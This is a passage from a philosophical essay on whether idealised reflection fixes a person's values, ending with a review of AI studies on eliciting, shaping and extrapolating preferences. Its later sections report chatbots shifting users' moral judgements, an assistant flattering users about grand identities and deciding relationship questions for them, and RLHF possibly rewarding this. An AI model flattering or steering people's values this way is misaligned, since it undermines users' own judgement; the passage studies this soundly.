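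Railton can partly answer this, because his adviser has to say what he would want in David's position, with David's present tastes. However, Railton concedes that an informed adviser may be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires. He also notes that simply reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect which preferences one expresses. He regards this as a problem of measurement, which calls for caution but doesn't show that people have no real interests to measure. That reply works best if the interests exist before anyone reflects on them. If reflection helps to create a preference, as Slovic thinks it often does, there may be nothing definite to measure beforehand.

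### From small effects to ideal conditions

The experiments described so far are weak evidence for the third premise. Most participants answered quickly, and many did not know what was influencing them. An idealised reflector would know all about the influence and could take as long as she liked. Some effects would probably vanish, as the gap between the two descriptions of lung cancer treatment nearly did when Macchi and Zulato made the figures clearer. With full information, the woman couldn't forget her pension while thinking as a daughter, or her mother's heating bill while thinking as an individual. So if a self-model affects her answer only by making her forget some facts, its effect should disappear under ideal conditions.

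The small effects don't show that ideal advisers would nearly agree, because circling "we" in a story barely changes how a student sees herself. A woman who has thought of herself mainly as a daughter for forty years might differ much more from one who has thought of herself mainly as an individual, and giving both of them every relevant fact might not resolve the difference. They could agree on how cold each flat would be and still disagree about how much it matters that one of the people in the cold is their mother.

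Railton gives some reasons to expect a definite answer. We can often say how someone's desires would change if they learned one new thing, as in his example of Lonnie, who learns what milk would do to him. A large change in belief is a series of small ones, so in principle we could work our way up to full information. Railton admits that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he calls a big "if". He also observes that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, which suggests that all of a person's beliefs together might determine their desires, though he calls this another big "if".

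A self-model could affect the order in which a person learns facts. Thinking as a daughter, the woman might start by talking to her mother, and by the time she read about poverty in old age she might see it mainly as her parents' problem. Thinking as an individual, she might read about poverty first and see it as her own. She would eventually learn the same facts either way, but what she learned first could affect how she interpreted the rest. Even specialists in ethics gave different verdicts on the boxcar cases depending on the order of the cases, though this doesn't tell us what would happen if they also knew about the effect and had unlimited time.

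Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to her. She regards this as brainwashing, but if she read the novel, she would be glad she had and think she finally saw things clearly. She can't tell whether ideal reflection should include the novel by asking what she would think after reflecting, because that depends on whether she reads it.

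Smith was more optimistic about convergence. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people have reasons to act only if everyone would share the relevant desires once they were fully rational, and that there are grounds for confidence that they would. If so, informed versions of one woman should certainly agree. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, points out that people will surely go on preferring different flavours of ice cream however much they know. Smith answers by counting tastes as part of a person's circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree with a wine drinker that a bar with very good wine would be worth visiting if he preferred wine.

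The same move might work for self-models. All the informed versions of the woman could agree that she should give her parents 50 if she sees herself mainly as a daughter and 20 if she doesn't. They would then disagree only as beer drinkers and wine drinkers do.

But some self-models are not like tastes. Sobel borrows a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard also wants not to be cruel, even if he someday wants to be. Cruelty is a moral matter, but Gibbard thinks people can also hold "existential" ideals, which concern what kind of person to be and aren't ones they expect every rational person to share. A woman whose ideal is to be a good daughter wants to help her parents even if she stops thinking of herself as a daughter, and she would regard that change as a loss. Another woman, whose ideal is independence,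 might call the same change growing up. Informed versions of these two women would disagree even about the conditional advice.

Sobel concludes that Smith needs people to lose such ideals when they become fully rational, or at least to agree on them, and he finds Smith's arguments for convergence inadequate. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now says that his book gave the wrong account of how reason can criticise basic desires. He still defends a similar theory of value and thinks the nature of agency can provide a better account. The third premise is therefore plausible for self-models that people hold as ideals, but nobody has proved it. Experiments can't settle it because no participant would be fully informed.

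### What accuracy can exclude

Accuracy is the most promising standard for choosing between self-models, and it rules some out. A student who thinks graduation will transform her because she read it in a researcher's leaflet has a false belief about her future that an informed version of her wouldn't have. A man who sees himself as the only person who can run his company may be wrong. We can correct such mistakes without knowing what either of them should value.

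A self-model is also more accurate when it leaves out fewer relevant facts. The woman is both a daughter and a future pensioner, so a self-model that includes both roles is more complete than one that includes either alone. Her adviser therefore has a good reason to remind her of the role she isn't thinking about.

But it doesn't tell her how much each role should count. "I am a daughter" is true whether she gives her parents 50 or nothing. "I want to be the kind of daughter who pays the heating bill" expresses an ideal that she can keep or abandon, but it can't be true or false in the way a prediction about next year can. Even theories about how long the self lasts may not be fully open to this test, since Parfit and Johnston could agree on all the facts about memory and character and still disagree about how much concern those facts justify.

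Another possible standard is that a person should still approve of a self-model after reflecting with it, but both self-models would probably meet it. The daughter would approve of having thought as a daughter, since it led her to the division she now thinks is right, and the individual would approve of having thought as an individual. Carlsmith makes the same objection to methods of idealisation, pointing out that someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might well describe the brainwashing as "seeing the light".

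The woman could instead ask which self-model she wants to have, as people often do with cravings they dislike. Carlsmith asks why a desire about one's desires should automatically take priority, since it is also just a desire. The woman might also have conflicting wishes about which self-model to use, and would then need a way to settle that conflict too. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure.

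The fourth premise looks strong for these standards. Someone could still discover a better standard, but it would have to do more than remove errors, and it is hard to see how it could rank one ideal above another without relying on some value.

### Reasons that come from an identity

Christine Korsgaard would accept much of this argument but deny that it reveals a defect. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that people can step back from any impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they need a *practical identity*, a description under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. A mother has a reason to get up at night for a crying child because she values herself as a mother. If she ignored the child for no good reason, she would fail to be someone she thinks worth being.

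On this view, if the woman valued herself under no description, she would have no reason to give anything to anyone, including her future self. Her self-model therefore doesn't distort reasons that she would see more clearly without it, and it would be a mistake to look for the division that she would endorse independently of any practical identity.

Korsgaard also distinguishes a practical identity from a role that a person merely has in mind. A banker who becomes greedier at work, and wishes he didn't, doesn't value himself under that description, so it gives him no reason to cheat.

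She thinks some identities are better than others. She argues that people can value particular identities only because they are human beings who need reasons to act, and that they must therefore value humanity in themselves and in others. This would rule out valuing oneself as a hired killer. Many philosophers doubt that the argument works, but even if it does, it doesn't rule out either the daughter's identity or the prudent individual's.

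According to van Gils (2019), the intuitive response when two acceptable identities conflict is to rank them. A parent who is needed both at home and at work decides that being a good parent is more important and goes home. Van Gils connects this response to a "Unification Ideal", according to which people should shape their identities into a clear framework for making decisions. The woman could rank being a daughter above being a future pensioner, but Korsgaard's view doesn't require this, and having several identities is partly why she can't decide.

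In the debate about informed advisers, Rosati objects that an account like Railton's can't properly address what kind of person to be, because it identifies a person with their current motives, and someone's ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by counting personal ideals among a person's motives, so an informed adviser can take them into account. But if a person has two ideals that conflict, the adviser faces the same conflict.

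### Choosing and aspiring

Carlsmith concludes that people can't leave every question about their values to an idealised self and must partly create themselves. One of his reasons is that no idealisation seems to be the final one. Suppose somebody says that his values are whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking each step. He could just as well have said a hundred copies and a billion years, and he might worry that the larger group would overrule the smaller one. If every step needs approval from a better version of himself, the approvals never end and no version can settle what he values.

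A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend doesn't have to obey that self. Even if he would become Voldemort under certain conditions, he can reject both Voldemort and the process that produced him. Carlsmith still finds it useful to imagine what wiser versions of himself would say, but he treats them as advisers whose advice he can refuse.

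This would let the woman hear from all three informed versions of herself and then decide which sort of person to be. One worry is that her decision would be arbitrary. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out account of how someone can choose without trying to meet a standard and still not choose arbitrarily. He suggests that such choices at least differ from picking one of two identical tins, because the chooser isn't indifferent.

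In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) thinks that people can't gain new values by choosing or endorsing them. Suppose a man asks whether he is right to value music. If he relies on his love of music to answer, he assumes what he is trying to find out. If he sets it aside, he learns only what somebody who didn't love music should think. And if he concludes that he ought to value something else, such as political activism, he doesn't yet value it.

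Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new values follow from the old ones, the person has only worked out what they were already committed to. If they don't follow, they seem to have arrived by accident or through somebody else's influence. Either way, the person doesn't seem to have created a new self.

Callard's solution is *aspiration*, in which people work towards values they can't yet fully appreciate. Someone who wants to love classical music might take a class, listen to pieces that still bore her and rely on a teacher who already loves them. She judges her progress by the standards of the listener she is trying to become, though she only partly understands those standards. Callard says that this later self has authority over the present one. The student's present desires and ideas cause her to act, rather than anything in the future, but whether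 those desires succeed depends on a self that doesn't exist yet.

Callard contrasts the aspirant with an investment banker who left Wall Street to go to clown school. He had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager, so he needed courage but had little to learn about his values. An informed adviser could have told him what he already knew. For an aspirant, Callard writes, it may be that "there is, as yet, no real you".

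The woman with the savings could aspire to be a more devoted daughter. She might now find the Sunday visits dull and give her parents 20, but suspect she is missing something her sister sees in them. She could go more often, ask her father about his youth and start paying part of the heating bill. If it went well, she might give 50 and understand why in a way she couldn't before. Her values would have changed partly through reflection, but also through spending time with her parents and learning from her sister.

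This makes the move from 20 to 50 look less arbitrary than simply deciding on it would, since she can do it badly, discover that she was wrong about the visits and give up. But she could also aspire to be more independent, perhaps with help from a friend who has escaped a demanding family. If she succeeded, she might look back on the 50 as a product of guilt. Both later selves would approve of the route that led to them. Aspiration explains how a person can acquire new values through her own efforts, but not which values she should have tried to acquire.

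### What the three divisions have in common

Suppose that the argument works and that ideal reflection leaves the woman's three answers as they are. They still have something in common:

| Self-model | Old age | Parents | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting individual | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Someone who will change greatly | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| A daughter | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Least given under any of them | 40 | 20 | 10 |

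However she pictures herself, she gives at least 40 units to her old age, 20 to her parents and 10 to charity. How she divides the other 30 depends on her self-model. If she sees herself as a lasting individual, she keeps all 30. If she sees herself as a daughter, she gives them to her parents, and if she sees herself as someone who will change, she keeps 10 and gives 20 to charity.

Someone who believes in idealised values can therefore say that the woman has reflective values that don't depend on how she pictures herself. Spending everything on a sports car would be a mistake by her own standards, because none of her informed selves would recommend it. Railton allows that an informed adviser might find several sets of wants equally good, and says this would make a person's good "pluralistic" but not problematic. A commenter on Gwern's summary compares the idea to baldness. Some people are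 clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly where baldness begins. If some informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, neither life need be better.

Someone who accepts the argument from self-models can agree with all of this and still say that she can't work out where the last 30 units should go, however much information she has. This is weaker than claiming that reflective values don't exist, but it matters to her parents, who could get 20 units or 50.

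The amount of agreement also depends on which self-models are admissible. If the woman could seriously see herself as a nun with no possessions, and would then keep nothing for her old age, the agreed minimum for her pension would fall to zero. Agreement depends too on how we describe what she values. Sobel points out that two people who both want to listen to music may not both want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* played very loud. Similarly, the woman's informed selves may all value security and family, but so would many people who would divide the money quite differently. Agreement on such general values is easy to find but doesn't help her much in deciding how to divide her savings.

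She can still have reasons for how she uses the remaining 30 units. If she gives them to her parents because she wants to become a better daughter, she can explain her choice to her adviser and find out over the next few years whether she was right about the visits. She doesn't have to claim that every wiser version of herself would have done the same.

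## AI systems that elicit preferences or help people reflect

The woman's adviser could be a chatbot. AI companies already collect people's preferences to train their models, and many people ask an AI assistant for help with personal decisions. In both cases, people answer questions that somebody else designed, and those questions can give them a self-model even if nobody intends it.

### Ratings, open questions and interviews

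Most companies that build chatbots rely heavily on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The company then trains the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Raters often have to decide on their own whom they are speaking for. Suppose the woman compares two answers to a question about supporting elderly parents. As a user, she may like the one that tells her to put her own pension first, but as a citizen she may prefer the other, because she wouldn't want millions of people to receive the first. The company records only which answer she picks. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a simple comparison doesn't let raters separate what they want for themselves from what they think is good for the public.

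An open question lets people say more, but it can put them in a particular role. The PRISM survey asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to "imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave" and to describe principles it should always follow. This wording makes respondents rule-makers, and they may ask for more caution than they would accept as users. Everyone received the same wording, so the survey can't show how much the role affected their answers.

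Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the replies by the values they mentioned. Nearly half (49%) asked for truthfulness, while most of the other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as citing sources, relying on experts or being willing to give unpopular views. Some people wanted the AI to seem human, and others objected. Many distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request. The replies averaged 40 words, and the median respondent finished the whole survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes, so the researchers treat them as "top of mind" preferences. Most of these reported values probably involved little reflection.

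A chatbot interview can go further by asking about a person's past choices and the people they admire. This comes close to asking them what kind of person they want to be.

| Method | What the person does | Self-model the method tends to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Scores or compares answers | A user or a citizen, depending on how the rater reads the task |
| Open question | Writes principles for an AI | Someone who makes rules for a machine |
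| Chatbot interview | Explains choices and names role models | Someone with a character and a life story |
| Observed use | Accepts or ignores suggestions | Whichever role the person is in at the time |

### Separating built preferences from noise

If a person's ratings change, a company needs to know whether she is weighing different considerations or clicking without thinking. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into non-attitudes, preferences constructed on the spot, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences. An artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a misread question, and a genuine preference reflects a real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one.

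Researchers looked for people in PRISM who had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as an unsettled genuine preference. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers counted this as a non-attitude because there is little in a routine greeting to have a view about. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers think the score depended on whether the rater saw the answer as balanced or evasive at the time.

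A person's self-model could produce the second pattern. She might find the neutral answer fair when she thinks of herself as a music fan but evasive when she thinks of herself as a mother.

The method relies heavily on the researchers' judgment of the content. They treat a swing as a non-attitude when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, so every swing on generic content predictably ended up in that category. The rater who gave 87 and 54 might just have been tired the second time. Because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, we can't use the figures to estimate what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

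Repeating the question within each frame would be a better test. Suppose a rater scores an answer three times as a user and three times as a citizen. If she gives 80, 84 and 82 as a user and 55, 51 and 53 as a citizen, the frame is changing her scores. If she gives 80, 52 and 83 as a user and 55, 84 and 50 as a citizen, her scores are mostly noise. This fits the researchers' view that a constructed preference still carries information as long as the framing stays fixed.

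Wording alone can greatly change how people rate a request. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Discarding inconsistent raters would shift the average rating as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters judged requests to be about 13 points more harmful on average, so dropping the other half would make the model stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves models trained on the data. Filtering could also remove people who have real values but move between self-models. Someone who always rates as a cautious professional would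 pass every consistency test, but the company would never learn what she wants as a mother.

### What people say drives their choices

An assistant could also ask people directly when they want its help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested how well people can answer. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of imagined emails and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The 16 emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine.

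Effort best predicted how strongly people preferred help with an email (a correlation of 0.597), while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet when people ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first (average rank 2.06) and effort second (2.18). They mentioned urgency in 20.3% of their explanations of individual choices, but 66% of people mentioned it when they looked back on the whole task. Part of that increase is probably because the later answers covered more themes, 2.8 on average compared with about one.

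The researchers then tested simple rules for predicting the choices. A rule based on what people said mattered was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all four factors equally and 61.3% for a rule based on the choices themselves.

These differences are small, and the last rule had an advantage because its weights came from the same set of choices. People had ranked urgency and effort almost equally, but the first rule gave them weights of 40% and 30%, which exaggerated people's mistake. With only 16 emails, the study could have missed a moderate effect of urgency. The study does suggest that people are poor judges of why they want help, but the "behaviour" it measured was a series of hypothetical choices.

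Lai and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that urgent emails are stressful and therefore easy to remember. The other is that people may give reasons that protect their identity as careful professionals, because needing help with a deadline sounds better than wanting to avoid effort. The second explanation is the researchers' interpretation. They did not vary or measure professional identity, and they wrote all of the emails around the job of a project manager at a large technology company. An experimenter could test this explanation by asking some people about emails to their boss and others about equally demanding letters to a relative.

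The researchers recommend that assistants learn from what users do and show users the patterns they find. This would suit email, where a wrong guess does little harm. It works less well for the smoker who wants to quit, because an assistant that learned only from his purchases would keep offering him cigarettes. People also act in particular roles, so an assistant that observes the woman only at work would learn little about her as a daughter.

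### A dialogue about respect

Some systems try to help people work out what they want before recording it. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built one that learns a single person's idea of good behaviour. It works as follows:

1. The user names a value, such as respect, and the system shows her a few contrasting examples of how an AI agent might behave.
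2. She says whether each example is respectful, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she could consider.
4. She responds to the guesses and suggestions. If her view has changed, she judges the examples again.
5. The system shows her the example it is least sure how to classify, and she explains her verdict.
6. A language model uses the whole conversation to classify new examples as she would.

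The fifth step uses a simple measure of uncertainty. If *p₁* is the probability the model gives to "respectful" and *p₀* the probability it gives to "disrespectful", then the uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

An example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.2, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9, so the system would ask about the second.

In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent was respectful as it gathered apples in an orchard it shared with three others. They spent an average of 16 minutes on a reflective dialogue with the system and then labelled 50 more examples. The system predicted their labels with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without the dialogue. In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when someone would be harmed either way. Accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it,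 but with so few people, the size of this gain is very uncertain (4 to 27 points).

People's ideas of respect differed a great deal. One participant cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own part of the orchard, while three others each considered seven features. Only two participants relied on exactly the same set of features. This helps explain why a conventional model trained on everyone's labels together did no better than chance in the orchard. People agreed more about the car, where the same kind of model, trained on 30 labels from each person, reached 77%, well above the reflective system, which used only six examples per person.

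The dialogue also changed what some people meant by respect. Seven of the 21 judged the examples again, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be. A person who hadn't thought about litter might be glad to be reminded that picking it up is considerate.

But participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue, so the system was partly predicting views it had helped to form. The simpler version had to predict the same labels without using the suggestions that might have changed them. Some of the nine-point gain could come from the system's influence on people rather than a better understanding of what they already thought. Asking people to label some examples before the dialogue as well would show how far their views had moved.

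### An interview that looks for values

An earlier design starts from a theory of what a value is. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria people use in choices that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant for catching up with an old friend might look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Being open is only a practical requirement, but she cares about intimacy in itself. More precisely, the paper defines a value as a set of things a person attends to in a certain kind of choice, when she considers attending to them part of living well.

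This definition excludes slogans. If someone says "abortion is murder", the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects and what the person attends to when making their own choices. If they can't say, it asks about a time when they lived by the value, and then about somebody they admire. It turns the answers into a "values card", which the person can edit.

The researchers tried this with 500 Americans. Each chose one of three requests a user might make to an AI, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and discussed what the AI should consider in its reply. They then read stories about people who had moved from one value to another and said whether each person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers added a link between the two values to a "moral graph". They then used a ranking method similar to the one Google developed for web pages to identify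 the values that participants considered wisest in each situation.

The median participant took 15 minutes, 97% of participants ended up with a card, and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. The final graph contained 85 values and 100 links. In the abortion case, the highest-ranked value was one that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, although nobody had designated them as experts.

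The interview does more than a rating to supply people with a self-model. The researchers look for "meaningful" choices, which people see as reflecting their character or identity. If the chatbot asked the woman with the savings about such a choice, she might describe the week she spent nursing her father. She would be less likely to mention setting up a pension payment, which feels like administration, so a card could record her concern for her parents but leave out her concern for her own old age. This fits the finding that people attribute few neutral preferences to the true self.

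Feeling well represented is relevant evidence, because reflective values depend on endorsement. But participants reported this straight after the interview, and the choice-blindness experiments showed that people often accept and defend answers they never gave. Asking participants again a few weeks later, without showing them the card, would be a stricter test.

A more serious problem with the votes about wisdom is that the researchers instructed GPT-4, which wrote the stories, to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants could disagree, but they didn't read an equally good story about somebody moving the other way. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive story could sway people and that they don't yet know by how much. They also note that they asked participants which values the participants would use themselves, although an AI would apply them. A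 father might want his priest to appeal to tradition when advising his daughter but not want an AI to do so.

### Meeting a future self

Other systems change how people picture themselves. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) let people aged 18 to 30 chat with a simulated version of themselves at 60. Users first described their lives and goals. The system then aged their photograph, and a language model invented a life story for the older self. In the chat, the older self told users how things had turned out, using phrases like "when I was your age".

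The final sample included 344 people. Some chatted with a simulation of their future self for 10 to 30 minutes. The others talked to an ordinary chatbot, only filled in the questionnaire about their lives, or did none of these. The researchers measured how similar people felt to their future self, how vividly they could imagine it and how positively they felt about it.

| Average change on a seven-point scale | Future self | Ordinary chatbot | Questionnaire only | Neither |
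|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall continuity with future self | +0.42 | +0.06 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Similarity to future self | +0.58 | +0.03 | +0.13 | −0.06 |
| Consideration of future consequences | −0.01 | +0.09 | +0.19 | +0.04 |
| Insight into oneself | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The chat made people feel closer to their future selves, but the conditions did not differ significantly on the measures in the last two rows. The researchers measured everything immediately afterwards and did not ask people to save money or say what they valued. They cite a study in which bank customers who saw images of their future selves were 16% more likely to contribute to a retirement account. That study is better evidence about motivation, but it used pictures rather than a conversation.

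The increase in similarity is partly built into the design. The system based the older self on the user's present goals and described it as successful, so a young woman who wants to teach biology would meet a contented retired biology teacher. Many users remarked that their future self seemed to share their values, which the design made almost certain. Such a system would probably make the woman with the savings feel more like a lasting individual, whether or not she is going to change. A system that showed her an older self who looked like her but had unfamiliar goals and values might have the opposite effect.

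### Persuasion and flattery

Assistants can also change people's judgements about right and wrong. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative. They discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that avoided the moral question. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated the act above the midpoint of the nine-point scale, and for severity if they had rated it below.

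Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating in the leniency condition fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the chat and was 6.81 at the follow-up. For the 26 people whom the chatbot also urged towards severity, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the other cases barely changed.

The first rating determined the direction of persuasion. This is a weakness because very high and very low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again. The researchers say that further analyses ruled this out, but assigning the direction at random would have been more convincing. The researchers also conclude that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but someone can notice a persuader and still like it.

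The changes lasted longer than most of the effects of self-models described so far, but they were only changes in reported judgements about particular cases. People's views on how severely to punish the offenders changed less consistently, and participants didn't have to give anything up. Teng and colleagues call the result a change in moral values, but a participant who had heard a good argument for the manager may have applied the same values differently.

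In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, leave value judgements to Claude, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the rates were higher for topics like relationships.

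In some conversations, the assistant declared a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said what to do about the relationship without asking what the user cared about. In others, it flattered users by confirming that they had a grand spiritual identity. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. A company that uses such approval for RLHF may teach its model to flatter people or decide for them.

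Flattery about who someone is could affect their values by changing their self-model. In Brotzeller's experiments, people who reflected on surprising feedback about themselves tended to change their self-ratings. If an assistant keeps telling the woman that she is a selfless daughter, she may come to see herself that way and give her parents more. Sharma and colleagues could not test this because they observed conversations without a comparison group. Users who already believed they had a special destiny may have sought the assistant's confirmation.

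They also judge these conversations by whether users' value judgements are "authentic", and say that each person must discover their values for themselves. Some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me", which is good evidence that they did not endorse what they had sent. The standard is harder to apply when a value is still forming. The woman who aspires to be a more devoted daughter learns from her sister, and nobody would call the result inauthentic for that reason. An assistant might help her in the same way.

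None of these studies varied people's self-models directly and then measured their values. *Future You* came closest. It randomly assigned people to a conversation designed to change how they saw themselves over time, but it did not then measure their values. Teng and colleagues measured moral judgements but tried to change them with arguments. Combining the two designs would be straightforward. An assistant could talk to some people about their future selves and to others about their families, for the same length of time and without giving advice. Everyone would then divide some real money, and do so again a month later.

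### Making influence the thing to govern

If assistants are bound to influence what people want, companies can't train them simply to satisfy preferences, because an assistant could succeed by changing the preferences. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose governing the influence itself. They model a person's preferences and beliefs as things that change over time, in response both to what the system does and to how it presents information and asks questions. The system should try to improve the person's wellbeing within five constraints:

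- It should not create too much conflict between the person's wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back at the end.
- It should not change the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The third constraint compares the person's expected preferences with the system to what they would have been without it, or with some other standard of comparison. If Δₜ is the difference at time *t*, the constraint limits both the total and the size of each difference:

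Δ₁ + Δ₂ + ... ≤ B, and every Δₜ ≤ δ

Suppose the woman would go on giving her parents 20 units a month without the assistant, but after talking to it she gives 25 in the first month, 32 in the second and 40 in the third. The differences are 5, 12 and 20, a total of 37. If the total may not exceed 30 and no single difference may exceed 15, the assistant has broken both limits by the third month.

The calculation depends on what would have happened otherwise. If her mother would have phoned in the second month and moved her to 50, the assistant's result of 32 counts as pulling her away from her parents. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right comparison varies and suggest that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor.

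The other constraints also allow a system to choose her values for her. It could reduce the conflict between her pension and her parents by persuading her to care less about either one. She might endorse the result afterwards, but she would be judging it with preferences the system had given her. Successful brainwashing can produce this kind of endorsement too, as in Carlsmith's example of the person who wants only paperclips.

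So someone still has to decide which influence is good, and forbidding all influence would not avoid the problem. Kanwal and Tran discuss Carroll and colleagues' earlier proposal that a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so a cautious system would often do nothing. That would be a poor way to treat an addict who wants help, and Kanwal and Tran agree that harmful preferences sometimes call for intervention. They admit that their framework can't determine which changes are improvements without further moral commitments.

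They reply that every system already makes such commitments, and that it is better to state them where others can object. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks the framework claims to be neutral, but it doesn't settle who should set the limits. A company that earns money from the woman's pension has an interest in how much she saves.

### Questions for someone with several self-models

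A savings assistant could question the woman under more than one of her self-models, without deciding which is right. It might ask how she would divide the 100 units as someone planning for old age, and a few days later how she would divide them as a member of her family. This takes more of her time, and her second answer may drift towards her first. Asking twice also suggests to her that the answers ought to differ. The assistant can reduce these problems by varying the order and letting her name the roles that matter to her, but somebody still chooses which roles it suggests.

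A company collecting preferences from thousands of people could avoid the hint by giving each person one version at random, but this would make its estimates less precise. If it splits 1,000 raters into two equal groups, its estimate of the difference between the groups will be about twice as uncertain as an average across all 1,000.

The assistant should also tell her how each question may have affected her answers. It could say that it had just asked about her parents and that people sometimes give more to their families after such questions. Disclosure is easy, but it may not be enough. Teng and colleagues cite research in which biased AI writing tools shifted people's attitudes even after the researchers warned them about the bias. A warning might also lead her to overcorrect and dismiss a concern for her parents that she would otherwise have stood by.

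If her answers differ, the assistant should show them side by side with the reasons she gave for each. An average would hide the disagreement, and averaging her three original divisions gives her parents 30, a figure she never chose. Seeing the conflict may make her uncomfortable or lead her to compromise just to seem consistent. The record must be accurate and easy to correct, because people can come to believe a false report of their own views. A company that stores a list of how her answers change could use it to manipulate her, so this measure creates a privacy risk that a single answer would not.

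Then she should make the decision herself, including which role should count for which part of it. Her choice will still depend on how she sees herself at that moment, but she will make it with the alternatives in front of her. This is slower than receiving a recommendation, and many users would like it less, judging by the approval that Claude's users gave to conversations in which the assistant took over. Some people will sincerely want to delegate the decision. The assistant can respect that by offering a provisional division of the decision among their roles, provided it says which self-model the division assumes.

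Asking again later would show whether the answer lasts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of questions when repeating them all is impractical. The same approach would work here, with more repetition for decisions that are hard to undo. The assistant should ask again before showing her the earlier answer, or she may copy it. A different answer after six months could mean that the first was a passing reaction, that she has learned something from helping her parents, or that the assistant has changed her mind. The assistant would have to ask her which, and until then it should avoid commitments that she can't reverse.

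## AI systems that extrapolate what a person would want

Instead of asking questions, an AI system could predict what the woman with the savings would say after years of thought. Predicting what a person would want after reflection they have not done is called *extrapolation*. People have proposed it for patients who can't speak for themselves, and for machines so powerful that following requests literally could be disastrous. In both cases the system must start from some model of the person, which the person may have no chance to correct.

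### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), discusses what a machine far more capable than people should try to do, assuming its builders could give it any goal. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what Fred would choose under improved conditions, such as knowing where the diamond is.

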